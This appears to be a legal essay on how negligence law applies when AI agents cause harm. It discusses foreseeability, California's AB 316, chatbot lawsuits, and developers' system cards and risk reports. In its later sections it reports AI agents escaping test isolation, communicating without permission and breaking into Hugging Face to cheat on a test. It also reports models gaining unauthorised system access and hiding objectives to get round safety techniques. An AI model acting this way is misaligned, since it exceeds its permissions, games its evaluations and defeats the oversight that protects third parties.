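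A developer that lets a neural network learn its own rules has likewise chosen accuracy over being able to explain the results. It could have used a simpler method, such as a decision tree, whose steps people can read, but the product would have been less capable. A developer also chooses to make an agent independent. In reinforcement learning, it rewards good results and lets the model learn how to achieve them, so it gives up the ability to specify what the model will do in every situation. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let a developer escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that it built in.

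Abungu argues that a system's complexity does not excuse its unpredictability, because developers chose the complexity and could make the system more predictable by designing it differently. He sees spending on interpretability research, which companies might cite in their defense, as an attempt to repair a problem they had put second to performance. He also argues that developers cannot excuse carelessness by showing that the whole industry uses the same methods. A similar defense based on custom failed for the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*.

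He then proposes how courts should treat personal injuries that autonomous agents cause:

- States whose rules on foreseeability already favour plaintiffs would keep them.
- Judges who now examine the particular facts at duty would ask a broader question. They would treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's agent as foreseeable. Judges who presume a duty but can deny one on policy grounds would do so only in extraordinary cases, such as a threat to national security.
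- Juries would continue to examine the facts at breach and proximate cause, so the developer could still argue there that it took reasonable care or that the injury was a freak accident.

The patient would not have to trace her injury to a particular design choice. Abungu compares this with cases where courts shifted the burden of proof to the defendant because the defendant's conduct had left the plaintiff without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. A lifeguard would have been a witness, so the California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that the lack of one had not caused the deaths.

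Abungu expects critics to say that his proposal would unsettle negligence law and discourage useful products. He replies that it covers only a narrow group of cases, and that careful developers could still win on the question of breach. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating argue that liability for harm nobody could foresee won't make anyone more careful. Abungu finds this objection more persuasive but incomplete. Foreseeability would still matter later in the case, he says, and helping injured people obtain legal protection is worthwhile in itself. Developers might also respond by building more transparent systems.

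The proposal is sensible as a rule about duty. It would stop a judge from ending the hospital case merely because nobody had predicted the details, and would leave the experts' disagreement to the jury. But the argument behind it shows only that developers chose unpredictability, not that the choice was careless. Car makers also choose to build cars that go fast enough to kill people, and that choice is not negligent in itself. A developer that wanted a fully readable product might have to give up on highly capable agents, since nobody can build one out of a decision tree. The patient would still have to show that releasing the agent was unreasonable.

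### When no known precaution would have worked

Whether negligence law allows this argument is disputed. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants tort law to play a large part in governing AI. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) warned that a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation would leave a vacuum where forms of accountability were emerging. But he doesn't think negligence is enough. In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases, a court can't name a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take, so it can't find the developer negligent.

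His argument relies on economists' distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is slightly prettier. The extra miles increase the risk to pedestrians for very little benefit, but if he drives carefully, hardly any judge would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that route. Weil thinks developing a frontier model is like choosing the longer route, so a court can find a company negligent for how it develops the model but not for deciding to develop it.

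Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a substantial risk that it will behave dangerously can just as easily count as a lack of care in releasing models. Even if it is a choice about whether to engage in an activity, courts have long held that some things are too dangerous to do at all, as *Lance v. Wyeth* did for drugs. People also accept the ordinary risks of driving, but they have not similarly accepted the release of models that might do serious harm in ways their makers can't control. He thinks a developer that told a jury it had no way to reduce the risk, and released the model anyway, would invite punitive damages.

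Ramakrishnan is more persuasive than Weil about what the law permits. He acknowledges that judges sometimes refuse to let a jury decide whether a company should have made a product at all, but they are not required to refuse. Weil is more persuasive about who will win, because expert disagreement matters most when the only precaution is to withhold the product.

Suppose an agent would do $10 billion of harm if it went badly wrong, and withholding it for a year would cost the developer and everyone else $300 million in lost benefits. Releasing it was reasonable if the expected harm in that year was below $300 million, and careless if it was above. Sceptics who put the chance of disaster at 1% would expect $100 million of harm, while worried experts who put it at 10% would expect $1 billion. The verdict depends on which experts the jury believes. If it believes the sceptics, the injured person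 gets nothing, even though the developer knew somebody might be hurt. Weil would fill this gap with strict liability.

The gap is probably narrower than Weil's description suggests, because a developer can often contain behaviour that it can't predict. It can, for example, limit which networks an agent can reach, require a person to approve drastic steps, or release the agent to a few customers first. If any of these precautions would have prevented the outage, the patient doesn't need to argue that the developer should never have sold the agent.

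### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has banned one version of the defence. AB 316, a 2025 statute, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. As Ramakrishnan notes, these defendants can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

This stops a developer from treating its agent like an independent person whose actions break the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the injury. Benhamou and Ferland had expected an AI's unforeseeable behaviour to break that link often.

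The statute expressly preserves a defendant's right to offer evidence on foreseeability and causation, and to argue that somebody else was partly at fault. The developer in the hospital case could not argue to a California jury that it isn't liable because the agent decided by itself to enter the hospital's network, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected such an agent to enter outside networks. The two arguments would use much of the same evidence, so judges will have to decide when a developer is making the prohibited one.

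AB 316 also doesn't specify how broadly the court should describe the harm, or require anyone to pay for an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented. The patient must still prove every element of negligence.

### When a person misuses the model

Nobody meant any harm in the hospital case, but a developer is in a different position when someone uses its model to commit a crime. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. The developer could easily foresee that some students would misuse what they learned, but making it pay for the theft for that reason alone seems wrong.

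Any widely useful tool will help some criminals, so courts often limit liability by finding that the seller owed no duty. The Restatement (Third) of Torts says that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits another person's wrongdoing, but it warns against sending every such claim to a jury. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. California's supreme court also relied on policy in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), when it held that employers owed no duty to protect their workers' families from catching COVID-19, partly because of the burden such claims would place on the community.

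Courts also differ on when a crime is foreseeable. Indiana's supreme court held that a shooting in a neighbourhood bar was not foreseeable, although violence in bars is common. California's supreme court took a broader view in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station had offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court upheld a verdict against the station because it should have foreseen that its contest would encourage reckless driving.

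The defendant's contribution to the crime seems to matter as much as how predictable the crime was. A developer whose model answers an ordinary programming question is like the car dealer, but one whose model encourages a user to attack somebody, or helps him plan the attack, is more like the radio station.

Some people in the industry would protect developers much more. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that only particular applications of AI should give rise to liability, not the general models underneath them. Ramakrishnan finds it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse, but he suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, because the fear of lawsuits could make developers withhold abilities that help far more people than they hurt. He also questions liability when a customer modifies a model. If a university carelessly retrains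 one to diagnose rare diseases, he doubts that any court would blame the original developer, unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

### What developers have argued in court

Ramakrishnan looked for lawsuits in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers said that they had taken reasonable precautions. Some have argued that a harm was unforeseeable, but they were referring to a user's actions.

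*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) produced the first important ruling. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her main claims, including negligence, and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Under Florida's zone-of-risk test, Garcia did not have to show that anyone had predicted what the chatbot would say to her son. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the death was foreseeable.

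The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, anticipated this defence in their complaint against OpenAI. They called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son, and that ChatGPT had mentioned it 1,275 times. Ramakrishnan reports that they also alleged OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into a week.

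In its answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. PC Gamer quotes the company as blaming, among other things, his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

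Defendants usually list every defence they might need, so one shouldn't read too much into the word "unforeseeable", but it fits poorly with the rest of OpenAI's case. Its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and a company can hardly say that it never foresaw a use it had banned. The 100 referrals are good evidence that OpenAI took precautions, but they also suggest that it expected some users to be suicidal. OpenAI would do better to argue that its precautions were reasonable or that they could not have saved Raine.

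OpenAI has a stronger argument about foreseeability in the lawsuits over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, has also sued (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

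The court will again have to choose how broadly to describe what happened. OpenAI probably could not have foreseen that this man would attack this campus, but it could certainly foresee that some users would ask for help with violence. Florida's broad test of duty favours the broader description, although a judge may be stricter when the immediate cause is another person's crime. The argument that OpenAI had no duty to warn also addresses only part of the claim, because a company with no obligation to call the police could still be careless in supplying a chatbot that encourages a killer.

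The litigation also involves a dispute over free speech. A widow whose husband died in the shooting has told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge in *Garcia* had declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. If another court holds that it is, a developer could win even if the harm was foreseeable.

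OpenAI has a weaker claim to ignorance in the lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an attacker killed eight people in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025, after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees had discussed telling the police, but the company decided against it. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026), OpenAI's motion to dismiss these cases focuses on duty. A therapist whose patient threatens a particular person may have to warn somebody, but OpenAI denies that a chatbot developer has any such duty.

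OpenAI also disputes the families' account of the conversations. It says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The families could reply that a careful company would worry about a user whose requests had to be refused that often. Judge Jacqueline Corley has allowed most of the material about the conversations to become public but has not yet decided the question of duty.

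California has grouped state-court suits over ChatGPT into a coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, so one judge can rule on the questions they share. A ruling there on how broadly to describe the harm could affect many families. More cases are coming elsewhere. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examines eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, all from October 2026.

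## What would a developer's own warnings and test results prove?

A developer can answer an outside critic by calling another expert, but a warning from its own staff is much harder to answer. Suppose engineers at the developer in the hospital case had written before the release that the agent sometimes entered networks it had no permission to use. The patient could use this to show that the developer knew of the problem, and would no longer have to prove that a reasonable developer should have known. Disagreement among outside experts would then matter much less. In *Feldman*, the regulator's doubts did not help a drug company that had already concluded that its product stained teeth.

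Her lawyer could also get such a document in front of a jury fairly easily. The rule against hearsay usually stops a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that it is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states broadly follow, exempt an opponent's own statements. The exemption covers what employees say about their work while employed there, so an engineer's email can count as a statement by the company.

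The developer can't do the same with its own reassurances, such as a blog post saying that the agent was safe. To prove that the agent was safe, it would have to call the people who ran the tests, or show that it kept the results as routine business records. It could still use the post to show what it believed at the time.

The patient can also use documents the developer hasn't published. Before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents the other asks for, except those the law protects, such as confidential legal advice. Most of what juries learned about the cigarette companies came from files obtained this way.

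### System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what problems emerged. It is usually the published document that comes closest to describing the product that caused the injury. If the card in the hospital case reported that the agent had strayed outside its task in 4 of 2,000 trials, the developer could hardly deny knowing that this could happen. If ordinary jobs resembled the trials, the developer would also have known roughly how often to expect it.

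A published warning may shift some of the blame. A supplier that read the warning and still gave the agent access to everything would probably share responsibility. But the patient never saw the warning and could not have protected herself if she had.

Risk reports are broader, because in them a developer argues for an overall judgement of how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, drew on experience with earlier models, the incentives created by training and the results of tests before release. It concluded that Anthropic's models had no dangerous, coherent goals of their own, though it acknowledged some misalignment in particular contexts.

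Such a report can help both sides. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in February that two of its models were more vulnerable to harmful misuse in certain settings where they operate a computer. Anthropic said that in some tests the models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. It still rated the overall risk it was assessing as low but not negligible. Someone injured because of this weakness could use the report to prove that Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic could use the same report to show that it had looked for the problem and carefully assessed how serious it was. A jury would probably care most about what Anthropic did after finding the weakness.

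In another report, described in a news story on Webull, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It had seen models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but thought catastrophic harm was unlikely to follow. A low risk of catastrophe can justify expensive precautions under Learned Hand's formula. It is also weak evidence about the risk of a smaller accident, such as one hospital losing its computers for a day.

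A safety framework is a policy in which a developer commits to particular precautions once its models reach defined levels of capability or risk. It is useful evidence because the company wrote it before the accident, so hindsight could not have affected its view of what was prudent. If the developer in the hospital case had promised to test any agent of this kind on outside networks and then skipped the test, most courts would let the jury hear about it. They would not treat the broken promise as conclusive proof of negligence, since a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires.

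Companies also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic explains in its current policy that an earlier version committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped that approach because a developer that paused alone might let the least careful companies set the pace of development. This may be a good policy argument, but it is a weaker answer to an injured person, because a company owes reasonable care even if its rivals take none. The injured person could also use the older version to show which precautions the company once thought necessary.

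### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a document called an S-1, which includes the main risks to its business. Anthropic's S-1 became public on October 26, 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts risk factors on 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing.

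Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic also told investors that agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable legal claims.

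A company that had signed such a document could not credibly say it had never imagined an agent hurting a stranger. But most of these warnings would prove little more than that, because they are about AI in general and don't identify a fault that an engineer could have fixed. The California court in *Echeverria* made a similar distinction when it held that knowing talc was unsafe in some way was very different from knowing it might cause cancer.

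Securities law also encourages companies to list too many risks, because shareholders may sue over a danger that the company left out but rarely over a listed one that never materialised. Readers disagree about how alarming Anthropic's filing is. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the filing's risk factors the wildest in history, whereas Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down.

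Anthropic made a much more specific disclosure when it said that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, Mills reports, a model obtained administrator access, changed system settings and read somebody's personal information. A plaintiff whose network an Anthropic agent had damaged would learn more from this disclosure than from any warning about risks to humanity. Companies have a legal reason to be this specific. In a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, the Ninth Circuit held that investors can be misled when a company describes a risk as merely possible although it has already happened.

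Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is relevant to fears about AI systems pursuing their own goals, but the hospital patient's case doesn't depend on the agent having goals of its own.

Executives' public statements raise similar problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. He speaks for the company, so the hearsay rule would not keep the figure out, but a judge could exclude it as irrelevant or too frightening, as the judge in Musk's lawsuit did with talk of extinction. Amodei's warning in September 2026 would fit an ordinary negligence case better. He said that within a year, and perhaps within six months, an AI might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet. Anthropic could reply that he was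 predicting what future systems might do, but a plaintiff injured a year later would ask what the company had done in the meantime.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has provided the best example so far of a developer documenting its own warning signs. In July 2026, it was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in an attempt to cheat on the test.

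Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents had done in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway.

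OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the company's staff had noticed before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports a June alert that OpenAI disclosed in a longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent communicating without permission, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to |
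| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff on call decided that the test could continue |
| July 5 | The security team opened an incident and made repairs, and the tests later resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI detected unusual activity, traced the attack to its own agents and said so publicly |

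If Hugging Face sued, the first three rows would be central. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' communication or understand its significance. This would be a weak defence to negligence, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work. A jury could also ask why the team that noticed the problem in May had not made sure those leaders heard about it. The leaders' ignorance would help OpenAI more against punitive damages, which in California depend on what senior managers knew.

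OpenAI's best argument is that its staff had seen agents break rules inside a test but had not seen them attack another company. It called the incident "unprecedented". One of the outside investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, described it as absolutely wild and discussed what was surprising about it. But OpenAI was testing these agents on their ability to hack, with some of its usual safeguards reduced. Once it knew that they could reach the internet, it could have foreseen without much difficulty that they might hack somebody. OpenAI had isolated them to stop them affecting the outside world.

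Experts also disagreed about whether the company had been careless. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of a security start-up, who said that the testing was "totally normal" and that the industry had done it for years. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, thought it was probably slightly reckless to let the agent get so far. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test did not appear to be particularly well isolated or monitored. All three spoke in July, before OpenAI had published the earlier warning signs, which would make Saxe's view harder to defend in court. (He himself thought that better planning could have limited the breach.)

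OpenAI wrote in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This isn't an admission of negligence, because a jury should judge the company by what it knew in June. But OpenAI published a list of those signals, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that nothing could have alerted it.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues would be less useful to a plaintiff on this point because it did not cover the earlier incidents. It also isn't OpenAI's own statement, so the hearsay rule would limit its use as proof of what the agents did, though the investigators could testify in person. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could redact non-public information.

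Government lawyers are already using OpenAI's account. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August, and others asked it to preserve internal documents. Bernard and Hendrix report that some of the state lawsuits filed in October cite OpenAI's admissions about the incident, and Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

### What the next developer can foresee

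Before July 2026, a developer could plausibly argue that the danger of agents attacking strangers' computers was found only in research papers. OpenAI now describes the incident as a "warning shot" for the world and expects many other companies' models to reach comparable capabilities soon. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models also broke into real systems during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

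Although OpenAI's statements are not admissions by any other developer, a plaintiff could use them to show that the warning existed and that any competent developer would have read it. If the agent in the hospital case went on sale after these reports, its developer would find it very hard to argue that the general kind of harm was unforeseeable. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, observed in July that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

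The incident is weaker evidence of how likely the patient's accident was. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack software, had reduced their safeguards, and had given many of them tasks that may have been impossible, whereas the agent in the hospital case was doing a routine job for a customer. Its developer could reasonably argue that agents behave differently in ordinary work, but it would need its own test results to support that.

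Some warnings will never become public. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. That remark would be hard to use in court, since nobody could question the employee, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use it to decide which documents to request. California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but Booth explains that the requirement covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. These laws therefore didn't require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. A developer with unreported incidents knows more than its competitors do, and a court would judge it by that greater knowledge.

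### Repairs made after the accident

After the incident, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly, restricted internet access further and spent more on monitoring. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using later safety measures like these to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. States have similar rules, although California's does not apply to strict liability claims.

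The rule exists partly so that companies don't hesitate to fix a danger for fear that the repair will be used against them. Another reason is that people often improve things that were already reasonable. If the hospital developer limited its agent to approved networks the day after the outage, the patient could not use the change to prove earlier carelessness. She could mention it if the developer claimed that such a limit was impossible, because the rule allows evidence that a disputed precaution was feasible.

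The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in the case. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's August safeguards to prove negligence, but a person injured by an OpenAI agent in 2027 could, because OpenAI would already have known about those precautions. Most courts also apply the rule only to the defendant's own repairs, so a patient suing a different developer could use OpenAI's August safeguards to show that the precautions were known and practical. Many federal courts distinguish a repair from an investigation into what went wrong, so OpenAI's published findings might be admissible even in a case where its new safeguards were not.

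### When employees disagree with the company

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the risk that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic responded by pointing to its safeguards and its support for industry-wide measures.

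Anything Coxon said after resigning from Anthropic is not the company's statement, so a plaintiff would probably need him to testify. Hubinger still worked there and was speaking about his own field, so a court might treat his words as the company's under the hearsay rule. That would let the jury hear his estimate, but it wouldn't make the estimate Anthropic's official view, and the company could call colleagues who disagree.

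Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low and that he worried about much more capable systems that AI might help build. A plaintiff injured by a current model would gain little by quoting him, because Anthropic's lawyers would make sure the jury heard these statements too.

An objection is much stronger evidence if it concerns the product that caused the injury and reached somebody who could have acted on it in time. An engineer's message asking a manager to delay the hospital agent because it had entered the wrong network twice that week would help the patient's case more than an open letter about extinction. But one engineer can be wrong, and companies employ safety staff to raise objections. The exchange could be some of the developer's best evidence of care if the manager investigated the complaint and recorded sensible reasons for going ahead, or some of the most damaging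 evidence against it if nobody replied.

OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers is harder to judge as evidence. In October 2026, the Associated Press reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a breach of trust. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three denied this account and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was part of his job.

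If a jury believed the researchers, it might infer that OpenAI did not want outsiders to learn about its models' risks, which would resemble the evidence that Monsanto had avoided testing Roundup. If it believed OpenAI, the dismissals would be about confidentiality and would not show anything about the models' safety. Either way, a plaintiff would need to find out which dangers the researchers had discussed and whether one of those dangers caused her injury. Without that connection, a judge could reasonably keep the whole dispute out of the trial.

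## Does the prospect of liability make developers safer, or less willing to look for risks?

The developer in the hospital case would have an easier trial if no engineer had written that the agent entered the wrong networks. But engineers record such problems so that somebody will fix them. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives a company a reason both to find and remove dangers and to avoid looking for them.

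### The case that liability improves safety

A developer that sells an AI agent keeps the revenue, while strangers bear much of the risk. If the developer has to pay for their injuries, it saves money by spending $1 million to prevent $3 million of harm. Economists have studied liability this way for decades, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the basic model. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it was careless, so safety spending gives it a legal defence as well as reducing accidents.

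That defence is stronger if the company can show what it did. Kierans and colleagues argue that keeping good safety records lowers a company's legal exposure, and cite research on nuclear power by Debra Decker and Kathryn Rauhut. Judges, lawyers and insurers told Decker and Rauhut that thorough documentation of how an operator manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. But nuclear operators also answer to a safety regulator, so this doesn't show what records a company would keep if nobody required them.

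Lawsuits also uncover information. A plaintiff who must prove carelessness has to find out which precautions the company considered and why it rejected them. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that plaintiffs' lawyers have helped start car recalls in this way, and studies that found damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it lost in court. He also points out that negligence law strengthens the position of cautious people inside a company. Its lawyers can tell managers that following the best testing practice will help protect the company if something goes wrong.

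In *Borel*, the Fifth Circuit held that asbestos manufacturers had a duty to test their products. A similar duty for AI developers ought to remove any advantage in staying ignorant of risks, because a court would treat a developer as knowing whatever proper tests would have shown.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, explained why this often fails in practice. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, was writing about chemicals that cause diseases such as cancer years after exposure. Her argument has four steps:

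1. A person who thinks a chemical made her ill must produce scientific research showing that it can cause such an illness. Without it, she loses before anyone asks whether the manufacturer should have done more testing.
2. The manufacturer is best placed to do this research, because it knows what is in the product and can often keep that secret. Victims and government laboratories rarely have the money or time.
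3. If the manufacturer does no research, most victims therefore can't prove causation, and the manufacturer's failure to test costs it nothing.
4. If it does the research and finds a danger, it has produced the evidence that victims lacked, and has also proved that it knew.

Wagner called the third step "immunity for ignorance" and the fourth a "penalty for knowledge". A manufacturer that tested thoroughly might be able to use the state-of-the-art defence, but she thought this too uncertain to be much of a reward, because some states did not allow the defence and plaintiffs could usually choose where to sue. A jury might also decide that the testing was slightly inadequate, and any bad results would then count against the manufacturer.

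At the time, more than 80% of the chemicals on sale had no toxicity research. Only about 17% of the notices companies had to send the government about new chemicals contained any information on long-term safety. These figures fit Wagner's theory, but they don't show how much of the missing research was due to liability. Wagner blamed the law only in part, and many companies might have skipped testing anyway because it is expensive and customers seldom reward it.

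Margaret Berger, another law professor, made a similar argument in the same year. Ramakrishnan quotes her on why a company may conclude that it is not in its "best interest to test and disclose". He thinks the problem could be worse in AI. AI developers face much weaker regulation than makers of cars and chemicals, whose regulators can demand tests or punish companies for failing to disclose. Society also depends heavily on AI developers to discover what their models might do.

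His best example concerns how a developer releases a model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can run a private copy. When criminals use such a copy to attack a company, the victim may never be able to show which model they used. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers, the victim could have used its logs to show this. So the riskier form of release leaves less evidence of causation, and a developer worried about lawsuits might choose it for that reason. A jury could find that choice itself careless, so negligence law partly corrects the problem, but only if the victim can trace the attack to the model.

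How far the chemical cases apply to AI depends on the injury. Wagner limited her argument to hidden harms, since people can usually prove the cause of an immediate harm without the manufacturer's help. The hospital outage is immediate, and the computer records would probably identify the agent, so its developer would gain little by not testing it. A chatbot's effect on a user's mental health over many months is much more like the effect of a chemical.

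Outsiders can also test a released AI model much faster than a chemical. A government cancer study in animals took about six to eight years when Wagner wrote, whereas a researcher with access to a model can run thousands of trials in a day. This makes it harder for developers to remain deliberately ignorant of a model's risks, unless they use the model only internally.

Frontier developers also publish a lot of bad news about their own models in system cards and risk reports, which a simple version of Wagner's theory would not predict. Ramakrishnan accepts that self-interest doesn't explain everything they do, but thinks it would be unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers. Liability probably discourages work more when outsiders can't see it. A company may run the standard tests, since everyone would notice if it didn't, but not pay for a second study of a strange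 result. Or it may discuss the result in a meeting rather than in writing.

### When a negligence rule rewards research

Whether negligence law encourages research depends on what a court asks. Shavell (1992) modelled this question mathematically in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. According to the summary of the results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), strict liability leads companies to do the right amount of research, but only some versions of negligence do.

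An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its agent has a fault that would cause $100 million of injuries. A $10 million safeguard would prevent them all. Without more information, the safeguard isn't worth buying, because the expected harm is only $5 million. But a $1 million test would reveal whether the fault exists. The developer clearly ought to run the test, because if it then buys the safeguard only when the fault exists, it will spend $1.5 million on average to avoid $5 million of expected harm.

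| What the court asks | Developer's expected cost if it doesn't test | Expected cost if it tests | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability: did the agent cause the injuries? | $5 million | $1.5 million | Test |
| Negligence: was the developer careless, given what it actually knew? | Nothing | $1.5 million | Don't test |
| Negligence: was it careless, given what it should have found out? | $5 million | $1.5 million | Test |

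The law's official question is the third one, because constructive knowledge is enough for negligence. On paper, then, the developer has the right incentive.

But the table assumes that injured people can prove their case even if the developer never ran the test. Wagner criticised Shavell for making this assumption. If victims could prove their case only a quarter of the time, not testing would cost the developer $1.25 million on average, which is less than the $1.5 million cost of testing. Neither the duty to test nor strict liability would change that. In this example, the developer has a reason to test only if victims could prove their case without the test at least 30% of the time.

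Expert disagreement probably lowers that figure. If outside researchers agree that agents have a certain fault, a plaintiff can use their work. If they disagree, the developer's own results may be the only evidence that would convince a jury, so the developer has more to lose by testing for the fault.

Negligence law can also encourage too much research. Shavell and another economist, Louis Kaplow, pointed out that a company that meets the standard of care pays nothing for injuries that happen anyway. It may therefore spend more to find out exactly what the standard requires than the information is worth to anybody else.

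### How jurors treat a company that weighed the risk

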